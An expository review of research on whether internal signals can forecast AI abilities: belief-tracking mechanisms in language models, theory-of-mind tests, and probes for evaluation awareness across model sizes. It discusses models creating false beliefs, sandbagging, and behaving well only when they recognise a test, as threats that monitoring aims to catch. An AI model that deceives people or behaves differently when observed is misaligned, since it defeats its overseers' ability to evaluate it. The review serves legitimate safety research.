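Both of these possible precursors are also behavioural, because the researchers found them by asking the model different questions, without reading its internal activity. An internal signal would have to give better warning than both a test of scene facts and the belief test itself.

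### Altered stories and current models

Larger commercial models passed simple false-belief stories some time ago. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a study by Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children. It also describes a 2023 reply in which Ullman changed the stories slightly so that the character no longer had a false belief. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original stories but failed the altered ones.

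That particular weakness has shrunk. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case newer models had seen the published ones in training. They found that reasoning models handled such changes better. The researchers think these models have become more reliable at finding the answer, and see no evidence of a new kind of social reasoning.

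GPT-5 performs almost perfectly on a simple false-belief test. One experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) checked whether a model's own knowledge of where an object was would distort its judgement about a character who did not know. In every condition, GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100 per cent to the place where the character believed the object was. The older GPT-4o assigned it only 43 per cent in one condition and about 77 per cent in others.

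Researchers have therefore turned to nested beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. A question with four layers is not necessarily hard. If all four people watched the cake's last move together, that one event determines the answer at every layer. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different events a reader needs to work out the layers. In the benchmark Hi-ToM, only 2.5 per cent of the four-layer questions needed a different event for each layer.

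They then wrote 1,000 questions that do, and gave them to four recent models without asking for step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 35% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 33% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 49% | 15% |

The one-layer scores are lower than GPT-5's near-perfect results because these stories contain many more changes to track. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average to 90 per cent on one-layer questions about the prose versions of the stories. Turning on the models' extended thinking raised the average on four-layer questions to about 60 per cent.

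People also found the questions hard. In a small trial, they correctly answered about 7 per cent of the four-layer questions, compared with 42 per cent of four-layer questions that allowed a shortcut. The models had an advantage because people could not reread the stories while answering. The results show that current models still make mistakes with deeply nested beliefs, but not that they do worse than people. Many deceptions need only one or two layers of belief anyway.

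### What a right answer shows

The main dispute is over whether false-belief tests measure what they are meant to measure, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls construct validity. Researchers disagree about this even for people. Rivière and colleagues cite work in which people's false-belief scores agreed poorly with other measures of social understanding and predicted little about their behaviour. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite work in which people's scores were stable across tests and correlated with abilities such as detecting lies. A correlation found in people might not hold for a model that reaches the same answer in a different way.

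A model can also answer correctly while making mistakes about who knows what. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, asked models to list all the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 short stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 81 per cent of ordinary questions about the stories correctly, but its lists scored only 62 out of 100 on a measure that penalised both missing and mistaken beliefs. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was absent.

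The low list scores partly reflect strict marking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 judged the matches. Scores rose by 14 to 19 points when a different judge replaced GPT-5. The mismatch between the two kinds of test is more convincing because it also appears in the rankings. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models at listing beliefs and last at answering the ordinary questions.

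Even a correct method for solving false-belief stories might have little to do with minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) replaced the character with a photograph. Someone photographs a food truck, the truck moves, and the model has to report where the photograph shows it. The photograph is out of date in the same way as a character's false belief. The models they studied solved both kinds of story with largely the same machinery, which the models also used for outdated copies of data in computer code. Success on a false-belief story may therefore show a general ability to keep an old record separate from the present facts. That ability would be useful to a deceiver, but a model could acquire it from learning to program. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional machinery specific to beliefs.

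Critics also object that predicting what someone believes is different from acting on the prediction. *Position* (2024) calls these literal and functional theory of mind. It argues that existing benchmarks are "broken" because they measure only the literal kind, and reports that models good at one kind can be poor at the other, even in simple games with simple partners.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test the second ability. Two players, each with a profession, must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Both always know which of them has been told the other's profession. Suppose a chef and a gardener can choose from "oven", "spade", "herb" and "money". If each knows the other's profession, "herb" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the chef knows the other's profession, both should choose "spade", since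 the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, the neutral "money" is the best choice.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations, but struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Most of the other models, which were generally much smaller, succeeded only 20 to 30 per cent of the time when one player knew more than the other. They often treated their private knowledge as shared by both players. However, the researchers decided in advance which word was the rational choice, even though two players who both happened to pick "oven" would also have coordinated.

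Of these tests, the one closest to deception requires a model to change what someone believes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) gave models and people planning tasks that required them to create a false belief through their actions. GPT-5's success rate was about 25 percentage points higher than people's, while Claude Opus 4.1's was about 18 points lower. Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded. The comparison covers fully trained models from different families, so it cannot show whether belief tracking improved before the ability to create false beliefs. To find out, researchers would need to run both kinds of test on saved checkpoints of a model that eventually learns to do both.

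## The mechanisms that track beliefs in trained models

To watch belief tracking form, a developer needs to know which mechanisms to look for. A correct answer to a false-belief story doesn't show how the model reached it, so researchers have looked inside trained models that pass such tests. They now have a fairly detailed account of how several open models handle simple stories. Models also seem to use much of this machinery for other tasks, so treating its formation as a warning could easily cause false alarms.

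### Reading a character's view with a probe

The early work used probes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used short stories about belief. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The researchers added a statement to the end of the story and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained linear probes on these outputs to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think it was true.

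| Statement | True in fact? | Would Noor agree if she saw the swap? | If she missed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes | No |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No | Yes |

In Mistral-7B, a small open model, many heads outside the earliest layers carried the facts. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at Noor's view, but those on a small group in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Noor's view depends on the combination of what the statement says and what she saw. A linear probe can't compute that combination from two facts stored separately, so the model had probably combined them itself.

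Zhu and colleagues then tried steering the model, which meant pushing the activity of selected heads along the direction that marked statements the character believed but that were false. Mistral-7B's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33 to 66 per cent, while its accuracy on the matching true-belief questions fell from 95 to 85. Steering in a random direction changed almost nothing. The model therefore seems able to use this information, though the steering also made it somewhat too likely to answer as if a character was mistaken.

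Before steering, Mistral-7B did worse than guessing on false-belief questions, even though a probe could read the character's belief from the model's activity. If the same mismatch occurs during training, the probe's score might rise before the test score does, which would give early warning. Zhu and colleagues studied only finished models, so their results don't show whether this happens.

Bortoletto and colleagues followed this up in 2024 by comparing models of different sizes. They found that representations of belief improved with model size and instruction tuning, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). A signal that grows with model size is worth tracking, but it gives early warning only if it grows in models that still fail the test.

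Similar representations appear in models that process video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models on short animations of characters moving between rooms, where a closed door blocks a character's view. Probes on attention heads from the middle to the last layers could distinguish a character's perspective from the full facts.

Probes can show where a model represents what a character believes, but not the steps it uses to compute this. To use a circuit as a warning, researchers need to know those steps, because the early ones might form first during training.

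### Following one story through a model

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps a model uses to track characters' beliefs in a simple kind of story. In one such story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

As the model reads, it gives each character, object and drink a tag for its order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and so on. Prakash and colleagues call these tags ordering IDs. The model then copies the tags of each character and object to the drink that goes with them, so that the two drinks carry these records:

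| Drink | Character | Object | Drink's own tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| beer | first | first | first |
| coffee | second | second | second |

This binding step ties a character, an object and a drink together. When the question arrives, the model copies Carla's tag and the cup's tag to the last position in the text. An attention head there searches for a drink whose record contains the tags "second character" and "second object". It finds the coffee but retrieves only the drink's own tag, "second". A later head uses that tag to find the drink again and copies the word "coffee" to the output.

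Both searches use a mechanism the researchers call a lookback. The model puts one copy of a tag beside information it may need and another where it later needs that information. Attention then matches the two copies and brings the information forward. Induction heads also search for a record left earlier in the text, but they don't rely on a tag copied to both places.

A language model reads from left to right, so it processes the earlier text before it reaches the question. Labelling everything and looking it up later saves it from having to prepare an answer to every possible question.

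In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the steps happen in this order:

| Layers | What the model's activity holds |
|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | Order tags at the characters and objects |
| 33 to 38 | Combined records at the drinks |
| 34 to 52 | The tag of the right drink, at the last position |
| 52 to 56 | The model exchanges this tag for the name of the drink |

### Swapping tags between stories

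The best evidence for this account comes from patching experiments in which it predicts an odd result. One experiment uses a second story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks. Carla now goes first and fills her cup with tea, so the model should answer "tea", the first drink in this story, when asked about her cup.

Copying the activity at the last position from the second story into the model's run on the first changed the model's answer. When the activity came from a layer after 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases tested, because the model had already retrieved the word and the copied activity contained it. When the activity came from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer".

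"Beer" is the wrong answer for both stories. It makes sense only if the patch carried the tag "first" and the model then looked up the first drink in the original story, which was beer. A model that simply associated Carla with her drink would not be expected to answer "beer".

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's activity at the words "beer" and "coffee" with its activity at the same words in a version of the story with its two sentences in reverse order. This swapped the tags recorded at the two drinks but left the words unchanged. Patching in layers 33 to 38 made the model answer with the other drink, as the account predicts.

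### Adding what one character can see

In the story so far, neither character knows what the other has done, so if the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues then added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which change the right answer to "coffee".

The model handles this with a third lookback. It creates a tag at the sentence about who can see whom, and later text uses that tag to retrieve information about the character being watched. To locate this step, the researchers patched activity from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink:

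| Where they patched | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | After 31 |
| Both places together | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone. A lookback would produce this gap, because the two copies of a tag no longer match when only one is changed. The researchers are less sure what information the model retrieves. It seems to be the watched character's order tag, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

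Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, so it isn't peculiar to one model or size. The restaurant stories are simpler than a standard false-belief task, because a character who misses an action has no belief about it rather than a false one. But they report that the mechanism carries over to BigToM, the set of stories that includes Noor and her milk.

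All their experiments used stories that the model already answered questions about correctly. This works for studying a finished mechanism, but the same tests would probably find nothing at checkpoints before the ability arrives, because a patch can't redirect an answer that the model is only guessing at. The search for the name circuit in Pythia had the same problem. A monitor would have to test the mechanism's parts separately, for example by checking whether the model's representations of drinks carry their owners' tags before the model can use those tags.

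### Heads that detect an out-of-date belief

In a standard false-belief story, the model also has to choose between an old fact and a new one. Sahin and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by comparing stories that differ in only one respect. In one set, Alice sees a food truck, which then moves to another street:

| Story | Truck moves | Alice | Where she would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | From Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane | Misses it | Elm Avenue |
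| B | From Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue | Sees it | Elm Avenue |
| C | From Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue | Misses it | Juniper Lane |

Stories A and B have the same answer, but Alice's belief is out of date only in A. Her belief is out of date in both A and C, but the answers differ. The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from one story into another, and measured how far the logit difference moved towards the answer the copied output should produce. If a head carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, copying its output from A into B should make the model answer Juniper Lane, as if Alice had missed the move in B.

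Among the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, two largely separate groups emerged. Divergence heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, detect that a belief no longer matches the world. Retrieval heads, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieve the answer. Only five heads belonged to both groups. When a pair of stories differed in both respects, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two simpler comparisons (correlation 0.98). Gemma-2-27B showed the same split.

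The divergence heads seem to direct the retrieval heads' attention. Normally, when Alice has missed the move, the retrieval heads attend mainly to the old location. Sahin and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between false- and true-belief stories just before most of the retrieval heads. When they subtracted this difference from the activity in false-belief stories, the retrieval heads attended more to the new location. Adding it in true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

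This fits well with the lookback account. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal determines whether the model uses the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then fetches that value. Both groups studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so researchers could test this idea directly by changing the divergence signal and checking which tag the model looks up.

### The same heads for photographs and code

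Sahin and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs taken before or after the truck moved, and with short Python programs. In Python, a programmer can make a separate copy of a list or give the same list a second name. If the original list then changes, the copy keeps the old values, as Alice keeps her old belief when she misses the move, while the second name gives the new values.

For each task, the researchers had an effect for every head in Qwen. They correlated these sets of effects, counting negative effects as zero:

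| Tasks compared | Detecting divergence | Retrieving the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and code | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Photographs and code | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The pattern for detecting an outdated belief was closer to the pattern for outdated data in a program than to the pattern for an outdated photograph. If the attention heads followed subject matter, one would expect the belief and photograph patterns to be closer, because those stories describe the same events in similar words.

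A correlation shows that the same heads matter in each task, but they could be doing different things, so steering gives stronger evidence. The researchers took 22 divergence heads and calculated a direction for each task from the difference between that task's outdated and up-to-date examples. They added these directions while the model answered questions about beliefs. The belief direction moved the answer by 20.9 logits more than a random direction did, the photograph direction by 23.2 and the code direction by 15.6. Shuffling the directions among the heads removed nearly all the effect.

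The overlap was weaker in the other tasks. When the model answered questions about photographs, the belief direction had 68 per cent of the effect of the photograph direction, and the code direction had 23 per cent. On the code task, the belief and photograph directions had 36 and 39 per cent of the effect of the code direction. The tasks share a signal, but each probably also involves something specific to it.

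People appear to track beliefs differently from these language models. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which the right temporoparietal junction responded much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. Many psychologists take this as evidence that people have machinery specialised for thinking about minds. Nobody has yet found an equivalent in the models.

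The findings also rest on stories from only three templates, with one change in each, so the models could be using an abstract template of their own. Sahin and colleagues cite tests by Sclar et al. that used more varied stories, chosen to be hard. The older models GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored 9 and 0 per cent on those tests. Nobody has checked whether the divergence heads still control the answer in stories like these.

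### Sensitive parameters with a broader job

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly each parameter affected a model's answers to false-belief stories and their controls. They selected the parameters with the strongest effect, excluded those that mattered most for ordinary text, and replaced the rest with average values. Changing as little as 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters lowered its theory-of-mind score. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average score fell from 67 to 43 per cent, while changing random parameters had no such effect.

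But the damage extended beyond beliefs. The altered models also got worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most scored lower on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to how these models track word order. In Jamba, which encodes position differently, they found no small set of parameters with this effect.

Their detailed results support the same conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy barely changed on false-belief stories about mislabelled containers, from 68.5 to 67 per cent. It fell much further, from 94.5 to 69 per cent, on versions where the character knows the truth and the model only has to report it. For each model, the researchers reported the most harmful of about 25 settings, which tends to exaggerate the effect.

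A monitor built on these parameters would therefore mostly measure how well a model keeps track of its position in a text. Every language model has to learn this, even if it never learns to track beliefs.

### Belief heads through training

No published study appears to have followed the lookback mechanism, or the divergence and retrieval heads, through training checkpoints. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the heads they studied form during pretraining or later training sharpens them.

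The closest work on beliefs uses an easier task, in which the text states the belief outright. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, built an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments on other models. It gave Pythia-1B prompts such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles". The prompt then asked either what James thinks or where the final really is, which is New Jersey. The system identified one attention head that mattered for reporting James's belief and three that mattered for sticking to the facts, and switched them off in turn:

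| Pythia-1B | Reports James's belief | Reports the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 86% | 78% |
| Belief head off | 34% | 71% |
| Three fact heads off | 100% | 21% |

The score compares two possible answers, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Without the belief head, the model usually gave the true location when asked what James thinks. Without the fact heads, it usually gave the location James believed was correct when asked about reality. The belief head and the fact heads seem to have opposite effects on the answer.

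The system repeated these tests on checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 143,000, the end of training. The model could already report James's belief well at step 2,000, and its ability to stick to the facts developed later and more gradually. Switching off each group of heads hurt performance more as the corresponding ability grew. The heads formed alongside the abilities, so they gave no early warning in this experiment.

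The study's design made a lead time hard to find. The system looked for heads only in models that already scored above chance, and began following the belief head at a checkpoint where the ability was largely in place. The task may also need little more than copying, because "Los Angeles" has already appeared after almost the same words. Induction heads form in Pythia models at about step 1,000, shortly before the first of these checkpoints. This timing would fit the copying explanation, which Wang and colleagues do not test.

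The belief head could be an example of a false alarm. Rivière and colleagues found that Pythia models stay at chance on false-belief stories throughout training. Anyone who had treated this head as a precursor of success on those stories would have raised an alarm in Pythia-1B about an ability that never developed.

A monitor designed around a few heads in a small model could also miss most of the relevant heads in a larger one. Sticking to the facts took three heads in Pythia-1B but 25 in the 2.8-billion-parameter version, and the OLMo models showed the same pattern. Reporting a stated belief, however, depended on a single head in seven of the eight open models tested. The system found no such head in the eighth, the smallest Pythia, because that model was too weak at the task.

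### Checkpoint studies of binding

Researchers have also followed the binding step through training, but in small models that learn from programs and sums, without characters or beliefs. For *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a model with 38 million parameters on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j" among many irrelevant ones. When asked for the value of w, the model has to follow the chain back to 2.

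The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 steps, it learned only that the answer should be a number, and its accuracy stayed at about 12 per cent. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent as the model picked up the shortcut of giving a number from one of the first two lines. A second rise began at about step 14,000. By step 34,000, the model had developed a general method that passes the value along the chain from one attention head to the next, and the model eventually got more than 99.9 per cent of new programs right.

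The general method didn't replace the shortcut. Patching the finished model showed that it still used the shortcut in some programs where the answer was on the first line. A belief-tracking circuit might likewise develop on top of a habit such as naming the old location after the word "thinks". A monitor would then have to distinguish the circuit from the habit while both affected the answer.

The three phases are dated by changes in accuracy, so they don't show how early an internal signal could have predicted the last one. *Assign and Add* (2026) comes closer to showing this, in a small model that learned to add numbers, some of them represented by letters whose values it had to look up. Progress measures showed the lookup slowly beginning to form during the first 5,000 training steps. Accuracy on most tests jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the attention pattern that finds a letter's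 value sharpened.

This is the right order for a warning, and binding is an essential part of the lookback mechanism. But the model in *Assign and Add* had little else to learn. In ordinary text, binding helps with any passage that mentions two people and what they own, so it could form long before a model can track beliefs, or in a model that never learns to track them.

### False alarms from shared machinery

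None of these studies measured a false-alarm rate for belief tracking, so the following is an inference from their results. Developers train current models on a lot of code, and a model that confuses a copy of a list with a second name for the same list will make mistakes when predicting code. Divergence heads might form to make this distinction and set off a belief-tracking alarm in a model that still can't tell what Alice knows, much as Howe's previous-token heads caused false alarms once they had a second use.

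A better signal might come from whatever feeds the divergence heads. Each of the three tasks gives the model a different clue that something is out of date: Alice driving away in a belief story, the time the picture was taken in a photograph story, and the copy command in a program. The tasks may share the heads, but the model still has to learn separately that a person who has left the scene misses what happens there. The nearest known example of this more social mechanism is the lookback that handles who can see whom, which has been studied only with sentences that state this outright.

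The shared heads could still help rule out an ability. A model without any working divergence heads probably can't solve false-belief stories by this method, though it might develop another, as the BERT model did when researchers suppressed its grammatical heads.

Patching works only after a model starts to answer correctly, and sharing could also help with this problem. If a model learns to handle copied lists before it can follow beliefs, researchers could use the programs to find its divergence heads, then check at each later checkpoint whether a character's absence has begun to activate them. The OLMo 2 checkpoints are well suited to this test, and the smallest of those models could show whether the heads also form in a model that never passes false-belief stories.

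## Evaluation awareness: an internal signal measured across model sizes

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers have tried to forecast it for larger models, which the studies of belief-tracking mechanisms did not do.

A model that behaves well only when observed must first recognise that it is being observed, so evaluation awareness is part of strategic behaviour. It also makes behavioural tests a less reliable check on internal signals, because a model that recognises a test can behave better than usual or deliberately underperform (sandbag). A developer might then dismiss a correct internal warning as a false alarm because the test found nothing.

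Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests that it is. This is one reason researchers have tried to read the answer from the model's internal activity instead.

### A probe built from two answers

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such a probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. They worked in four steps:

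1. They wrote questions such as whether the model knew it was in an evaluation, and attached either the answer "Yes" or the answer "No". Each answer had a letter, A or B.
2. At every layer, they averaged the model's activity at the answer letter over all the "test" answers, did the same for the "not a test" answers, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is the probe direction v.
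3. For a new prompt, they measured how far the activity h at each token lies along that direction, and took the average:

score = average over tokens of (h · v)

4. They scored 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and calculated the AUROC.

Suppose three test prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two ordinary prompts score 0.5 and 0.1. A test prompt can be paired with an ordinary one in six ways, and it scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

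The probe that Nguyen and colleagues used in their later experiments scored 0.816 at layer 23. A random direction scored 0.517, and simple rules based on prompt length or the number of special characters scored just under 0.6. The researchers used the same 400 prompts to pick the best layer and to score the probe, so its score would be somewhat lower on new prompts.

They then applied the probe to existing tests for deception. It classified every prompt in an insider-trading test as test-like, along with 94 per cent of the prompts in a sandbagging test and 81 per cent in a roleplaying test. The figure for a fourth test, about lying, was only 37 per cent, perhaps because its prompts are short and resemble real situations. The probe also misclassified some real users' requests as tests because the requests resembled benchmark mathematics questions.

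### The claimed power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to models of different sizes. They report results for 15 models from four families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. The signal appeared to grow with size according to a power law:

distance of AUROC from 0.5 ≈ a × N^b

where N is the number of parameters and a and b are positive constants. They argue that this makes it possible to forecast evaluation awareness, and even deceptive behaviour, in larger models.

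The second part of that claim goes well beyond the evidence, because the probe measures whether two kinds of prompt produce different activity, not whether a model deceives anyone. The first part also has problems, because Chaudhary and colleagues did not hold back any models to test a forecast. The trend may also rest on fewer than 15 points, since the paper left the Qwen family out of its main analysis and names only ten other models.

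Measuring the distance from 0.5 also hides whether the probe scores tests higher or lower than ordinary prompts. If the scores in the example above had the opposite sign, the AUROC would be 0.17, which is still 0.33 from 0.5, but the probe would usually rank ordinary prompts as more test-like than real tests. Ignoring the order makes sense if the aim is only to find out whether the two groups differ, but a probe that gets the order backwards has hardly captured a model's sense of being in a test.

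Chaudhary and colleagues left out Qwen because its results looked anomalous and earlier work had found signs that Qwen models had been trained on some benchmarks. They report in an appendix that the signal did not grow with model size in the Qwen family. A forecasting rule that excludes a family for breaking the trend may still hold for the others, but a developer with a new model would not know in advance whether the rule applied to it.

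### Eleven models and a failed forecast

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurements on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether the same 400 prompts came from an evaluation or from real use. In this table, a depth of 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end:

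| Model | Parameters | Best probe AUROC | Depth of best layer | Right when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
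| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

As model size increased, the signal weakened steadily in Gemma 2, but rose, fell and then partly recovered in Qwen 2.5. A Llama model with only one billion parameters had the highest score overall.

These results show how badly a forecast can fail. Suppose a developer has tested the Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and wants to predict the 7-billion-parameter model. The two scores are 0.211 and 0.292 above 0.5, and the second model is six times the size of the first, so the exponent is

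b = ln(0.292 / 0.211) / ln 6 ≈ 0.18

The next model is 7/3 times as large, which gives

predicted distance = 0.292 × (7/3)^0.18 ≈ 0.34

The forecast is therefore an AUROC of about 0.84. The real score was 0.690, lower than that of the smallest model. A straight line on a graph of score against the logarithm of size predicts 0.83, which is little better. The power law would also take the AUROC past its maximum of 1 at about 58 billion parameters.

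Two points are too few for a good forecast, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score already suggested that growth was levelling off. But Manek thinks sparse data like these made the earlier trend look smooth. This criticism is fair for most of the model families that Chaudhary and colleagues studied, which contributed only one or two sizes each, but less fair for Gemma 3, which contributed five.

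The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest. Qwen is the only model that appears in both, and they agree that the signal does not grow steadily in it. Manek's results rule out a law that holds for every family, but not a rise in the families that Chaudhary and colleagues kept, because Manek tested Gemma 2 instead of Gemma 3 and nothing larger than 32 billion parameters.

Manek also checked whether Qwen's odd results came from having seen the test prompts in training. The Qwen models were no better than the other models at reproducing the rest of a question from its first 60 per cent. The test prompts were also harder for all 11 models to predict than similar prompts from the same dataset, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Neither check rules out less direct exposure, such as training on a lot of text about how people test AI.

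### A signal that moves between layers

In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the probe worked best near the end of the network in some smaller models and much earlier in the largest ones. The best layer did not move steadily earlier as model size increased. It was a third of the way through Qwen's smallest model, and it was later in Gemma's 9-billion-parameter model than in its 2-billion one. In the Llama models, the best layer was in the middle.

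A monitor that read only the last few layers, because they worked best at 3 billion parameters, could therefore miss the strongest signal at 14 billion. Searching every layer avoids this but has the same risk as searching every head, which is that some may appear to work by chance. The name circuit in Pythia models kept the same method as individual heads changed, but it is unclear whether the signals in early and late layers here have anything in common.

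Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent a prompt's overall context more abstractly, making the distinction available in earlier layers. A simpler possibility is that the best probe for Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model detected vocabulary rather than an understanding of the situation. That model has 48 layers, so the probe's depth of 0.02 corresponds to the first layer, and Manek appears to have recorded the activity entering each layer. At that point no attention head has moved information between tokens, so each list of numbers depends only on the token at that position. Averaging the scores would then amount to a weighted count of the words in the prompt.

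The prompts make this plausible. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports that those labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as deployment are real user requests. It also reports that even a direction built to contain no information about evaluation recovered much of each published score.

### The wording decides the trend

In the main experiment, Noël tested whether the trend with model size changes when only the probe's training prompts change. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six of presenting it as real use, then combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task itself identical. Each pair produced a separate probe direction for each of four Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

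Three of the pairs used the same evaluation wording and differed only in how they described real use. The correlations between their scores and the logarithm of model size were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. A researcher could therefore conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size or that it shrinks, depending on which pair they used. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Chaudhary and colleagues reported a trend within this range, as did Manek.

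Correlations based on four models are usually fragile, but chance differences between the test prompts do not explain these correlations. When Noël split the prompts in half and repeated the analysis, the trend for each wording was much the same. Two other model families also showed both rising and falling trends.

Only 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores came from differences between the models. Much more came from how particular models responded to particular wordings, so adding test prompts does little to make the scores rank the models consistently. On Noël's measure of this consistency, which runs from 0 to 1, the value would reach only 0.02 with one wording and unlimited test prompts, compared with 0.54 with unlimited wordings.

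Technical choices that published descriptions don't specify, such as which tokens to include in the average, also had a large effect. Chaudhary and colleagues had seen a related problem when they tested one model with three chat templates, the formats that mark who is speaking. The default template gave a much higher score than the other two.

Noël's criticism applies to how researchers compare models, and leaves open whether models represent being in a test. But it means that neither the rise nor the fall reported in the two scaling studies can support a forecast until someone finds the same trend with many wordings, and with test and deployment prompts in the same format.

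### What models detect, say and do

Even if a probe reliably detects evaluation awareness, the model may not use that information. Manek's table gives little reason to assume it does. Across the 11 models, there is almost no correlation (about −0.09) between the probe's score and the model's accuracy when asked about evaluation. Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model had one of the strongest signals but did slightly worse than guessing. However, the answers depend on how the question is worded, and the smallest Llama model gave a usable answer only 60 per cent of the time.

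Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) compared the signal with what models say when not asked directly. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In all six open models, the probe separated real conversations from an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At some layers, especially in Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to rank the two groups in the wrong order.

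The models rarely mentioned a test, and none showed signs of awareness in more than 6 per cent of its answers. The probe also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlations stayed below 0.19, roughly what a random direction produced.

Steering had a clearer effect. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activity towards the evaluator side, the models they steered mentioned a test more often. The average rating for expressed awareness rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model says, though pushing along it may have much the same effect as telling the model that it is talking to an evaluator.

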